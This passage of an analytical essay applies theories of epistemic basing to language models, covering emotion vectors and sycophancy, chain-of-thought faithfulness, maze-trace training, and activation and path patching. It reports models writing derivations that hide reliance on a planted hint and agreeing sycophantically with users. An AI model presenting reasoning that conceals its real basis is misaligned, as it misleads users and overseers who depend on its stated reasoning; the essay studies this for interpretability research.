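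Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, dispute the modulator role. They point out that human fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They argue that Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors influence its output like any other feature of the context, with no sustained shift in how it weighs incoming information, and they base this partly on the fixed structure of the model's computation. But even with fixed weights, an attention head uses the current activations to determine how much information to take from each earlier token, so adding an emotion vector could change how much it takes.

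We could test for modulation by varying the strength of the evidence while steering. For example, the painter could report one successful prediction or ten, with or without witnesses. If "loving" makes the model discount evidence, the difference between its answers to the strong and weak cases should shrink. If "loving" only pushes it towards agreement, all the answers should shift by about the same amount (measured in log-odds, so that probabilities near 0 or 1 don't distort the comparison).

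### Which roles would be deviant?

| Account | Conduit | Modulator | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Deviant if we include the state as a variable | Not deviant | Not deviant if the state itself counts as the evidence |
| Manifested ability | Not deviant on Turri's definition, deviant on narrower ones | Not deviant | Not deviant |
| Taking | Deviant, unless taking the evidence to support the answer sets up the route | Not deviant if the model takes the evidence to support the answer | Not deviant if the state amounts to taking the evidence to support the answer |

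A modulator may still make a model reason badly. If "loving" led the model to give too much weight to a painter's one success, that success would still be a basis for its answer. The model would be like Miss Improper, who uses her evidence but misjudges what it shows.

Most of the sycophancy results don't involve deviant chains from evidence. The painter's fear is no evidence that the paintings predict anything, so if it makes the model agree, an irrelevant fact has influenced the answer. A deviant chain requires a fact that is both relevant and emotionally moving. Suppose a user with a lung disease taught for thirty years in a school full of asbestos, and suggests that asbestos caused the disease. The exposure is good evidence for this, but it might also activate "loving" and so make the model agree with whatever the user suggests. The evidence would then cause the model to give a well-supported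 answer, but the model would have agreed just as readily if the user had blamed the school's paint.

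## Can written reasoning cause an answer without being its basis?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Like the emotion-like states in Sonnet 4.5, this text comes between the evidence in a prompt and the answer, but anyone can read it, and it usually looks like a list of reasons. It can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Even if the text affects the answer and states good reasons for it, those reasons may not be the answer's basis.

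### Four relations between a text and an answer

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It works out that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. The text and the answer could be related in at least four ways:

- The text is *idle*. The model would have answered 30 whatever it had written, perhaps because it worked out the sum while reading the question.
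- The text is a *rationalisation*. Something else, such as a hint in the prompt, settles the answer, and the model writes steps that lead to it.
- The text has a *content-blind effect*. It helps to produce the answer, but not through what it says about the triangle. Any text of the same length might have helped as much, by giving the model more computation before it had to answer.
- The text has a *content effect*. The model writes 13 and then uses that 13 in the sum.

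In principle, we could tell these apart by changing the text before the model answers. The table shows what we would expect in simple cases. In the rationalisation case, the prompt contains a false hint that the perimeter is 32 cm, and the text has no further effect.

| | Delete the text | Replace it with a text about another triangle | Change 13 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle text | 30 | 30 | 30 |
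| Rationalisation | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Content-blind effect | Often wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Content effect | Often wrong | Wrong | 31 |

Only a content-blind effect has the form of a deviant chain from a reason to a belief. If the text states a good reason but helps to cause the answer in a way that has nothing to do with what it says, the case resembles the brain glitch that leads from "all humans are mortal" to "I am mortal". Idle text doesn't cause the answer at all, so it resembles the trial evidence in the case of the juror who trusts her coin. In a rationalisation, the causation runs the wrong way, because the hint or the answer produces the stated reasons. A content effect is the counterpart of ordinary basing, whether the reasons are good or bad.

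Like its length, a text's emotional tone can affect an answer regardless of what the text specifically claims. Suppose a model writes that a dose of Tylenol could be fatal, which activates its "afraid" vector, and this vector makes the model call the dose dangerous. If any frightening sentence would have had the same effect, the answer didn't depend on what the text said about the dose.

One chain of thought can also combine several of these relations. The model may ignore one step and use the next, or write a step to fit a hint and then calculate from it.

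### Does the text affect the answer at all?

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, test for idle text by activation patching. They run a model on a question with a reasoning text and again without it. At one layer at a time, they replace the activations at the positions of the text with those from the run without it, and measure how much this lowers the log-probability of a given answer. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random positions outside the text. Leaving out some adjustments for very small numbers, their mediation score for a layer is

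$$\frac{\max(0,\; D_{\text{text}} - D_{\text{control}})}{D_{\text{text}} + D_{\text{control}}}$$

where the two $D$s are the drops in log-probability, counted as zero if the log-probability rises. If the drops are 3 and 1, the score is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they are 0.003 and 0.001, so a high score doesn't mean that the text matters much. It means that the text matters more than the control positions.

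| Task | Reasoning text | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps) | Facts and sub-questions from the dataset | 20 | Averages from 0 to 0.123 across 11 models |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | "Let's think step by step" | 10 | Almost always 0, at most 0.009 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | A worked solution from the dataset | 20 | From 0 to 0.868, with five at 0 |

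The StrategyQA scores varied widely between models, and larger models didn't reliably score higher. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which Microsoft trained specifically for reasoning, averaged 0.082, while phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, averaged 0.0065. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.056, but the larger Qwen3-4B scored zero at every layer. These averages cover all of a model's layers, and the effect was usually confined to a few of them, so the effect can be strong in those layers even when the average is low.

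Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret the low scores as signs that models often bypass their reasoning. The evidence for this is weak because the texts came from datasets, not from the models. In the TruthfulQA test, the supposed chain of thought was a single sentence that gave no reasons, so the model had no reasoning to bypass.

A score of zero can have other explanations. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may read the text in early layers and copy what it needs to other positions, so that changing the text's activations in later layers would not affect the answer. This can't explain Qwen3-4B's score of zero at every layer, but the score is also zero whenever patching the control positions does as much damage as patching the text. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, takes the study to show that answers are often causally independent of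 the text's content, but these scores can't establish that.

### Text written to fit the answer

The clearest example of rationalisation comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, by Jack Lindsey and colleagues. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation of several steps that gave a cosine as 0.8 and ended in 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal features behind the 0.8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint. It had written 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, so that the derivation would end in 4.

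The hint shaped the text, but the text may also have affected the answer. We could test this by changing 0.8 to 0.6 as soon as the model writes it. If the model then answered 3, the text would have had a content effect, and the model would be like a scientist who invents a measurement to get the expected result and calculates correctly from it. If the model still answered 4, the text would be idle, and the hint would be the likely basis of the answer.

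The hint is testimony that the answer is 4, which is a reason to answer 4. The model's answer also depends on the content of the hint, since the model would presumably have written 0.6 if the hint had been 3. Plantinga's leg, by contrast, would have hurt no matter who had startled him. So the route from the hint to the answer is not deviant, even if it runs through an invented number. The fault is in the derivation, which presents an answer the model took from the user as the result of a calculation.

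Omissions like this are common. In experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Barez and colleagues mention an objection that such tests can overstate the problem, but still consider the remaining failures dangerous.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for rationalisation in activations. They asked three small models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3 4B) multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag in the question's metadata, or an earlier answer that the prompt attributed to the model itself. They called a response motivated if the hint made the model switch to the hinted option. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded texts that mentioned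 the hint.

They then trained classifiers on the models' activations and compared some of these classifiers with GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the whole chain of thought.

| When | What the classifier had to detect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Whether the response would be motivated | 65–82% (AUC) |
| Before the reasoning | Motivated responses, among those that chose the hinted option | About as good as GPT-5 nano |
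| After the reasoning | Motivated responses, among those that chose the hinted option | Better than GPT-5 nano, though only slightly for Llama |
| After the reasoning | Which option the hint had pointed to | Over 86% accuracy for Qwen and Gemma, lower for Llama (chance is 20–25%) |

The figures in the first row are AUCs, not accuracies. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen motivated response a higher score than a randomly chosen response of the other kind, so guessing would give 50 percent.

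Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit to an answer early and then write a justification for it. The results fit this hypothesis, but a model may also be more likely to follow a hint when it is unsure of the answer, so a classifier could predict motivated responses by detecting uncertainty. The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, which also fits this explanation. If the classifier is detecting uncertainty, the model might still settle on its answer while it writes.

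The activations also carried information about the hint when the model didn't follow it, so finding the hint there doesn't show that the model relied on it. In one set of tests on Qwen, a classifier's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99 percent at the start of the text, close to chance in the middle, and 95 percent at the end. The model may have returned to the hint as it prepared to answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their classifiers use play any causal role. To find out, someone would have to remove the information about the hint near the end of the text and see whether the model switched back to its original answer.

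### Traces for the wrong maze

The best evidence that reasoning text might help regardless of its content comes from models trained to solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. A model had to give a legal path from a start cell to a goal cell.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models only on mazes and their solutions. They trained others to also write a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm, before the solution. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly chooses the most promising one, based on the distance travelled so far and an estimate of the distance left. The trace records each cell that A\* adds to the list or finishes with. For a third group, they shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with its own solution but another maze's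 trace.

The table shows how often these models, all trained on Wilson mazes, found a correct path on 1,000 new mazes of each type. Each type is named after the algorithm that generated the mazes.

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Drunkard's walk (cave-like) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

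The swapped traces helped about as much as the correct ones, although the models trained on them never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on a different type of maze, swapped traces did better than correct ones on all five types of test maze. On cave-like mazes, the models scored 95.4 percent with swapped traces and 62.1 percent with correct ones. The pattern was the same when they repeated the training from a new random starting point.

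These experiments compare ways of training a model but don't change what a trained model has written before it answers, so they leave two explanations open. Writing the trace may give the model extra computation for solving the maze, which would be a content-blind effect. Or learning to write traces may have improved the model's weights, so that it can now solve the maze without writing anything. In that case, the traces in the training data would be a structuring cause of the model's success, but the trace it writes for a particular maze would not help it solve that maze.

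Similar scores also don't show that models trained on correct and swapped traces solve mazes in the same way. On new Wilson mazes, when the model trained on correct traces gave a correct path, its trace was valid 97.7 percent of the time, so it may well have been taking the path from the trace. But in about 8 percent of its responses across all maze types, the trace broke no rule of A\* and the path still didn't match it, so the model didn't always follow its trace.

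A further experiment, with 50,000 mazes, gives some support to the idea that models learn to use correct traces. Accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped some of the traces, and recovered as the proportion swapped approached 100 percent. They conclude that traces need to be consistent, not correct. But we would also expect this pattern if a model learns to rely on traces when they are reliable and to ignore them when they are useless, and does worst when it can't distinguish the two cases.

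### Helping without being a reason

Suppose that writing a swapped trace does help a model find the path by giving it more computation. This effect would be content-blind but probably not deviant, because a trace for a different maze is no reason to think that this path is correct. The model's basis is presumably the description of the maze in the prompt, and the trace only helps it use that description. Similarly, pacing up and down may help someone solve a crossword clue, but the pacing isn't a reason for the answer. It looks more like what Ye calls an enabler.

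A causal chain from text to answer is deviant only if the text states a reason for the answer. A model trained on correct traces of maze searches would be an example if its traces helped only by giving it more computation. Each trace would describe a search of the right maze, and so support the path the model gives, but any other trace would have worked as well. One could test this by replacing the model's trace with one for another maze just before it gives its path. If the model still found the right path, the trace's content would not have mattered.

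The theories of basing would classify such a model differently. Ye would deny that the trace was the basis, because the model's taking the trace to support the path wouldn't be why the trace affected the path. Turri's definition seems to imply that the trace was the basis, since the model would have a stable disposition to reach correct answers after writing traces. The case of Joe, the reliable runner, raised the same problem, and Turri could give the same reply here, that the model wouldn't treat the trace as a sign of the right path.

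### Do large models work like this?

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it further on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the traces written as English sentences. They regard the results as largely consistent with those for the small models, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3 to 98 percent. However, training on solutions alone raised accuracy just as much.

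| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

In this model, swapped traces gave no benefit over solutions alone on any of these mazes, so there is no gain to explain by an effect that doesn't depend on the traces' content. Correct traces helped greatly on depth-first mazes, which suggests that their content mattered there, either during training or when the model answered. The comparison is imperfect because the model may have seen mazes during pre-training, and Valmeekam and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also cite a study in which pre-trained models showed a similar disconnect between traces and answers on question answering.

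The largest deployed models differ even more from the small maze solvers. They are much bigger, and developers usually reward them for correct answers that follow reasoning the models generate, instead of training them to copy an algorithm's traces. Training with rewards could make the text more useful to the models or less dependent on its ordinary meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that such text need not have a meaning people can interpret. Their experiments make it plausible that reasoning text in deployed models could have effects that don't depend on its meaning, but don't show that it does.

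### Where do written steps carry the answer?

Eight of the 20 maths problems in *Bypassing the Rationale* scored above 0.5, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that the model depends more on the text when a problem needs more computation. However, removing a worked solution removes both its content and the extra computation that came with it, so the scores can't separate their effects. The model, DialoGPT-large, is an old chatbot and may simply have copied the last number, since worked solutions usually end by stating the result. Copying is a content effect, but it would make the final line the basis of the answer, and the steps before it might have no effect. This is a real possibility, since *The Last Word Often Wins* found that a model often followed a wrong final answer despite correct working.

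A better method is to edit a model's own text in two ways, by paraphrasing it and by adding a mistake, which changes the meaning but little of the wording. If mistakes change the answer and paraphrases don't, the text probably has a content effect. Šekrst reports that Lanham and colleagues used both kinds of edit in 2023 and found that models varied widely in how far they relied on their text. Larger and more capable models seemed to rely on it less. Those models are now several generations old and were not trained to reason at length, as today's models are.

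Even when a text has a content effect overall, the model may not use every step. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 cm, then adds 13 cm to the other two sides without mentioning the correction. The 16 is not the basis of the final answer, though the rest of the text may be. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the related point that editing experiments can show whether reasoning text generally affects answers, but not whether a particular text reflects how the model reached its answer.

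Šekrst reports that Tutek and colleagues (2025) removed the information in individual reasoning steps from a model's weights and measured the effect on its answer. Some steps were essential and others decorative. But this shows only that the answer depends on information in the weights that the essential steps also express. The model could use that information directly and also write it down. The step would then accurately report the basis of the answer, even though the written text had no effect on it.

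Researchers could also look for the features through which a written step affects the answer. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. But a feature that is active during reasoning may have little to do with the reasoning's content. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes one that responds to words such as "then", "next" and "so", and responds just as readily to instructions for painting a room. If changing this feature altered the answer to the triangle problem, the text's effect might come from its step-by-step style. For evidence that the content affects the answer, researchers would have to test features that encode the written 13. Changing these to encode 14 should make the model answer 31.

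## How is a route through a network traced, and when does the tracing mislead?

Researchers trace a route through a network by changing an internal feature and observing how the answer responds. The logic of these experiments comes from mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect on an outcome among the routes through which it occurs. A mediator is an intermediate variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect. If evidence of an overdose affects a model's answer through its "afraid" vector, that vector is a mediator.

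Mediation analysis distinguishes three quantities:

- The **total effect** is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes and everything else responds as it normally would.
- The **direct effect** is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes but the mediator stays at its original value.
- The **indirect effect** is how much the outcome changes when only the mediator changes, to the value that the cause would have given it.

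"Direct" here means only "not through this mediator". As in McCain's account of basing, whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are chosen, and a direct effect may pass through many states that are not among them.

### A network with two routes

Consider another network that judges whether a bridge is unsafe, where $e$ is again 1 if a report describes cracks and 0 if it doesn't. Two internal units, $h$ and $a$, both copy $e$, and the output is

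$$y = h + 1.5a - 1$$

We can think of $a$ as an alarm unit and $h$ as a unit that simply records the cracks.

| Run | $h$ | $a$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cracks | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cracks | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Cracks, with $a$ held at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No cracks, with $a$ set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The cracks raise $y$ from −1 to 1.5, a total effect of 2.5. If we hold $a$ at its baseline of 0, the cracks raise $y$ by 1.0, so the route through $a$ accounts for the other 1.5. Setting $a$ to 1 in a run without cracks also raises $y$ by 1.5. The two methods agree because the contributions of $h$ and $a$ add up, which is often not the case in a real network.

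### Activation patching and path patching

Researchers estimate indirect effects in a language model by activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If researchers copy one component's activations from this run into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

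Researchers can also patch a single direction within a component. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activations on the two sentences, the patched activations are

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

This copies how far the first sentence's activations point along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ as it was.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) point out in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying a component's whole state gives the indirect effect through that component. If we copy the states at every position in a layer, we get exactly the total effect, because everything later in the model depends on those states. Copying only some of them can have a smaller or larger effect, so an indirect effect isn't always a share of the total. In two layers of Pythia-410m, a small open model, copying the states at two words of a movie review produced about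 120 percent of the total effect.

Activation patching changes a component's activations for every later part of the model that uses them. Path patching, an extension that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described in 2023, changes what one component passes to another while the rest of the model receives the original activations. It can therefore separate two routes that begin at the same component.

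### How backup behaviour hides a route

We can give the bridge network a backup unit, $b$, which turns on only if there are cracks and the alarm unit misses them:

$$b = \max(0, e - a), \qquad y = h + 1.5a + 1.5b - 1$$

In normal runs $a$ always equals $e$, so $b$ is always 0 and the outputs are the same as before. But suppose a researcher removes the alarm signal by setting $a$ to 0 in a run with cracks.

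| Intervention in a run with cracks | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 |
| Set $a$ to 0 everywhere | 1 | 1.5 |
| Set $a$ to 0 only where $y$ reads it | 0 | 0 |
| Set $a$ to 0 only where $b$ reads it | 1 | 3 |

The alarm contributed 1.5 to the answer, but removing $a$ everywhere changes nothing, so the researcher might conclude that the alarm played no part. The last two rows use path patching to show that removing the alarm lowers $y$ by 1.5 along one path and raises it by 1.5 along the other, through the backup unit.

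Inserting the alarm signal would have revealed the route, because if we set $a$ to 1 in a run without cracks, the backup unit stays off and $y$ rises by 1.5. The backup unit resembles Pedro Martinez in the clubhouse, who would have won the game if Curt Schilling hadn't. McCain's test for an actual cause also gives the right result if $b$ is in the model, since it lets us hold $b$ at its actual value of 0, and removing $a$ then changes $y$.

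Real language models do something similar. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) examined how Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, recalls facts. When the researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated by increasing its effect. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training, so the earlier hypothesis that models learn to compensate from dropout does not explain its behaviour. That leaves the behaviour puzzling, because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in use.

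Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the loss. They identified two mechanisms. One is the model's final rescaling step, which can magnify the remaining contributions when one is missing. The other is a small set of neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components contribute, and cancel less of it when a head is gone. Neither mechanism need be a second route for the same evidence. The rescaling, for example, can magnify contributions unrelated to the evidence the head carried. An unchanged answer after a removal therefore doesn't show that the model had a backup reason for it.

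A model can also have several routes active at once. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that combine memorised facts, rules of thumb and step-by-step algorithms. It cites a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues in which models did arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb instead of one algorithm. Such routes are easy to miss if a researcher records only the final verdict. If the bridge network had no backup unit and subtracted 0.5 instead of 1, either $h$ or $a$ alone would be enough for "unsafe". Removing just one of them would leave the verdict unchanged but lower $y$.

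### How an intervention can create a route

Backup behaviour makes a route that the model uses look idle. Makelov and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which an intervention seems to discover a route that carries nothing in normal running. They illustrate it with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output using three hidden units:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

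The first unit is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed but is 0 for every input. Only the third unit carries the number from input to output.

Now take the direction that combines the first two units equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch along it from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$. The two runs differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the patch adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the hidden units:

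$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output is 5, as if we had copied the third unit. But the third unit is still 1, and the patch has pushed the second unit to a value it never otherwise has. The patch measures how much the inputs differ from the disconnected unit's values and writes some of this difference into the dormant unit. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output, because the disconnected unit doesn't affect the output and the dormant unit has the same value in both runs.

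Makelov and colleagues argue that something similar happens in GPT-2 Small, an older language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went to a store and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 identify the repeated name by its position, and that later heads use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute very little.

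Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They patched between sentences with "Mary" and "John" in opposite orders in the first clause, so copying the position signal should make the model favour the wrong name. The table shows what percentage of the model's preference for the correct name (measured in log-odds) each patch removed, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. If a patch removed more than 100 percent, the preference reversed, and a negative percentage means it grew.

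| What the patch copied | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

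Copying one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the preference, whereas copying the entire MLP slightly strengthened it. This direction also lost most of its effect without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore, but the direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect. Other tests showed that the heads known to send the position signal write to the residual-stream direction, and that this direction closely matches what the later heads respond to.

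Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two routes that do carry the signal but normally cancel each other out, like the two paths from the alarm unit. Makelov and colleagues can't conclusively rule this out, but they consider it unlikely. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the direction's existence is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned. They also expect to find such a direction in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs were involved in that communication.

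### Is the route an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard effects like these as facts about how a network represents information, and think a good method should be able to find them.

Wu and colleagues first argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations. In the three-unit network, the third unit is plainly the one that carries the number. Its direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, and removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this remainder, from 5 into 1, gives an output of only 1.8, so the faithful direction loses 80 percent of its effect.

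This result depends on how we scale the remainder. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch gives 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss here, although Wu and colleagues say it would increase it. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because its remainder lies along the same line. The network has only one output, so its weights respond to only one direction, and the test can't separate the two cases however we scale the remainder. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so its results aren't forced in the same way.

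Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The model switched names in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the preference measure can mislead, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing half of the preference. This is a problem when the preference is weak, but GPT-2's averages about 33 to 1. Halving its log-odds leaves about 6 to 1, so the answer usually stays the same even though the patch has had a large effect. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often send the same signal, so changing just one may not switch the answer.

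In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object that a direction learned this way may do no more than produce the answer it was trained to produce. The objection seems right, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the direction was tested on new names and sentences.

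The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the three-unit network the distinction between faithful and misleading directions is artificial, because we could describe the same hidden layer with rotated coordinates in which the two swap roles. They think real models leave less freedom to choose coordinates, since attention heads and MLPs do different jobs. Wu and colleagues are right that a dormant pathway is a real feature of a network, and it may be useful to someone who wants to control the network. But to know the basis of an answer the model has already given, we need to know what produced it in that run, and a pathway that was inactive then can't be part of the explanation.

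### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the component that contains it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the component's states in two runs, and let $w$ show how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part of the state. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

$$(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

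and copying the whole state has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. If we split the state into parts at right angles to each other, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

In one of their examples, $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Copying the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ changes it by about 1.21, because this leaves out the perpendicular direction, whose effect is −0.21. If instead $w = (0, 1)$, the output doesn't depend on anything that differs between the runs, so copying the whole state does nothing. But patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5, again through the dormant pathway.

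DAS usually rewards directions for having larger effects, so it tends to choose them. In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching at 18,221 places that the change in the input could reach, each a region of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect even though copying the whole state had no clear effect, alone or in combination with another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the total effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state, its effect was close to that target, so most of the excess came from rewarding larger effects.

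In one case, researchers gave Qwen2.5-0.5B the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" and patched the verb's state in layer 10 with values from a negative review. Copying the whole state produced 9 percent of the total effect, but copying only its component along the learned direction produced 86 percent. The latter figure fell to 9 percent when they froze the model's attention weights, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The learned direction had worked mainly by increasing the model's attention to the verb.

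A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being misleading. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in GPT-2's residual stream has an effect of 140.7 percent, compared with 123.6 percent for the whole activation. The comparison measures how much of an effect the network itself produces at a place, but not whether the direction represents the right thing.

### Outside the normal range

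The misleading patch in the three-unit network works because it produces a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods, including DAS, produce such states. These states are hard to avoid. Suppose, for example, that a network's normal states for some category fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc.

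Grant and colleagues call this divergence *harmless* if it has no effect on later computation, and *pernicious* if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the researcher hasn't noticed. Whether it does harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. In the three-unit network, even the faithful patch produces a state that never occurs in normal running. Copying the third unit's value from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$, but the first and third units are normally always equal. This divergence is harmless because the output doesn't depend on the first unit.

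Measuring how far a patched state is from normal states doesn't identify the misleading patch here. The misleading state $(3, 2, 1)$ is about 2.4 from its nearest normal state, closer than $(1, 0, 5)$, which is about 2.8 from its own. Liu and Chen found the same problem in language models. They planted hidden pathways, inactive on every test prompt, in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the two main distance measures did worse than chance at identifying those interventions in all four models, with AUCs of 21 to 46 percent.

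Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at what happens *after* the intervention. It keeps later MLP neurons within the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. If $z$ is the log-odds between the two answers after the intervention, and $z_c$ is its value with the neurons restricted, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(z)\,(z - z_c)\big)}{\text{median size of the log-odds on ordinary prompts}}$$

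The same idea can be applied to the three-unit network by holding the dormant unit at 0. The misleading patch then gives 1 instead of 5, while the faithful patch still gives 5. In the language models, the test identified successes that relied on planted pathways with AUCs of 82 to 100 percent when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal. A refined version helped in some models, but Liu and Chen regard this case as unsolved.

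When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. This shows that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one exists, but not how often ordinary models have one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The risk therefore seems greatest when a researcher trains a direction to produce an effect where the model doesn't represent the information.

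### Checks on a traced route

These papers recommend or test several checks:

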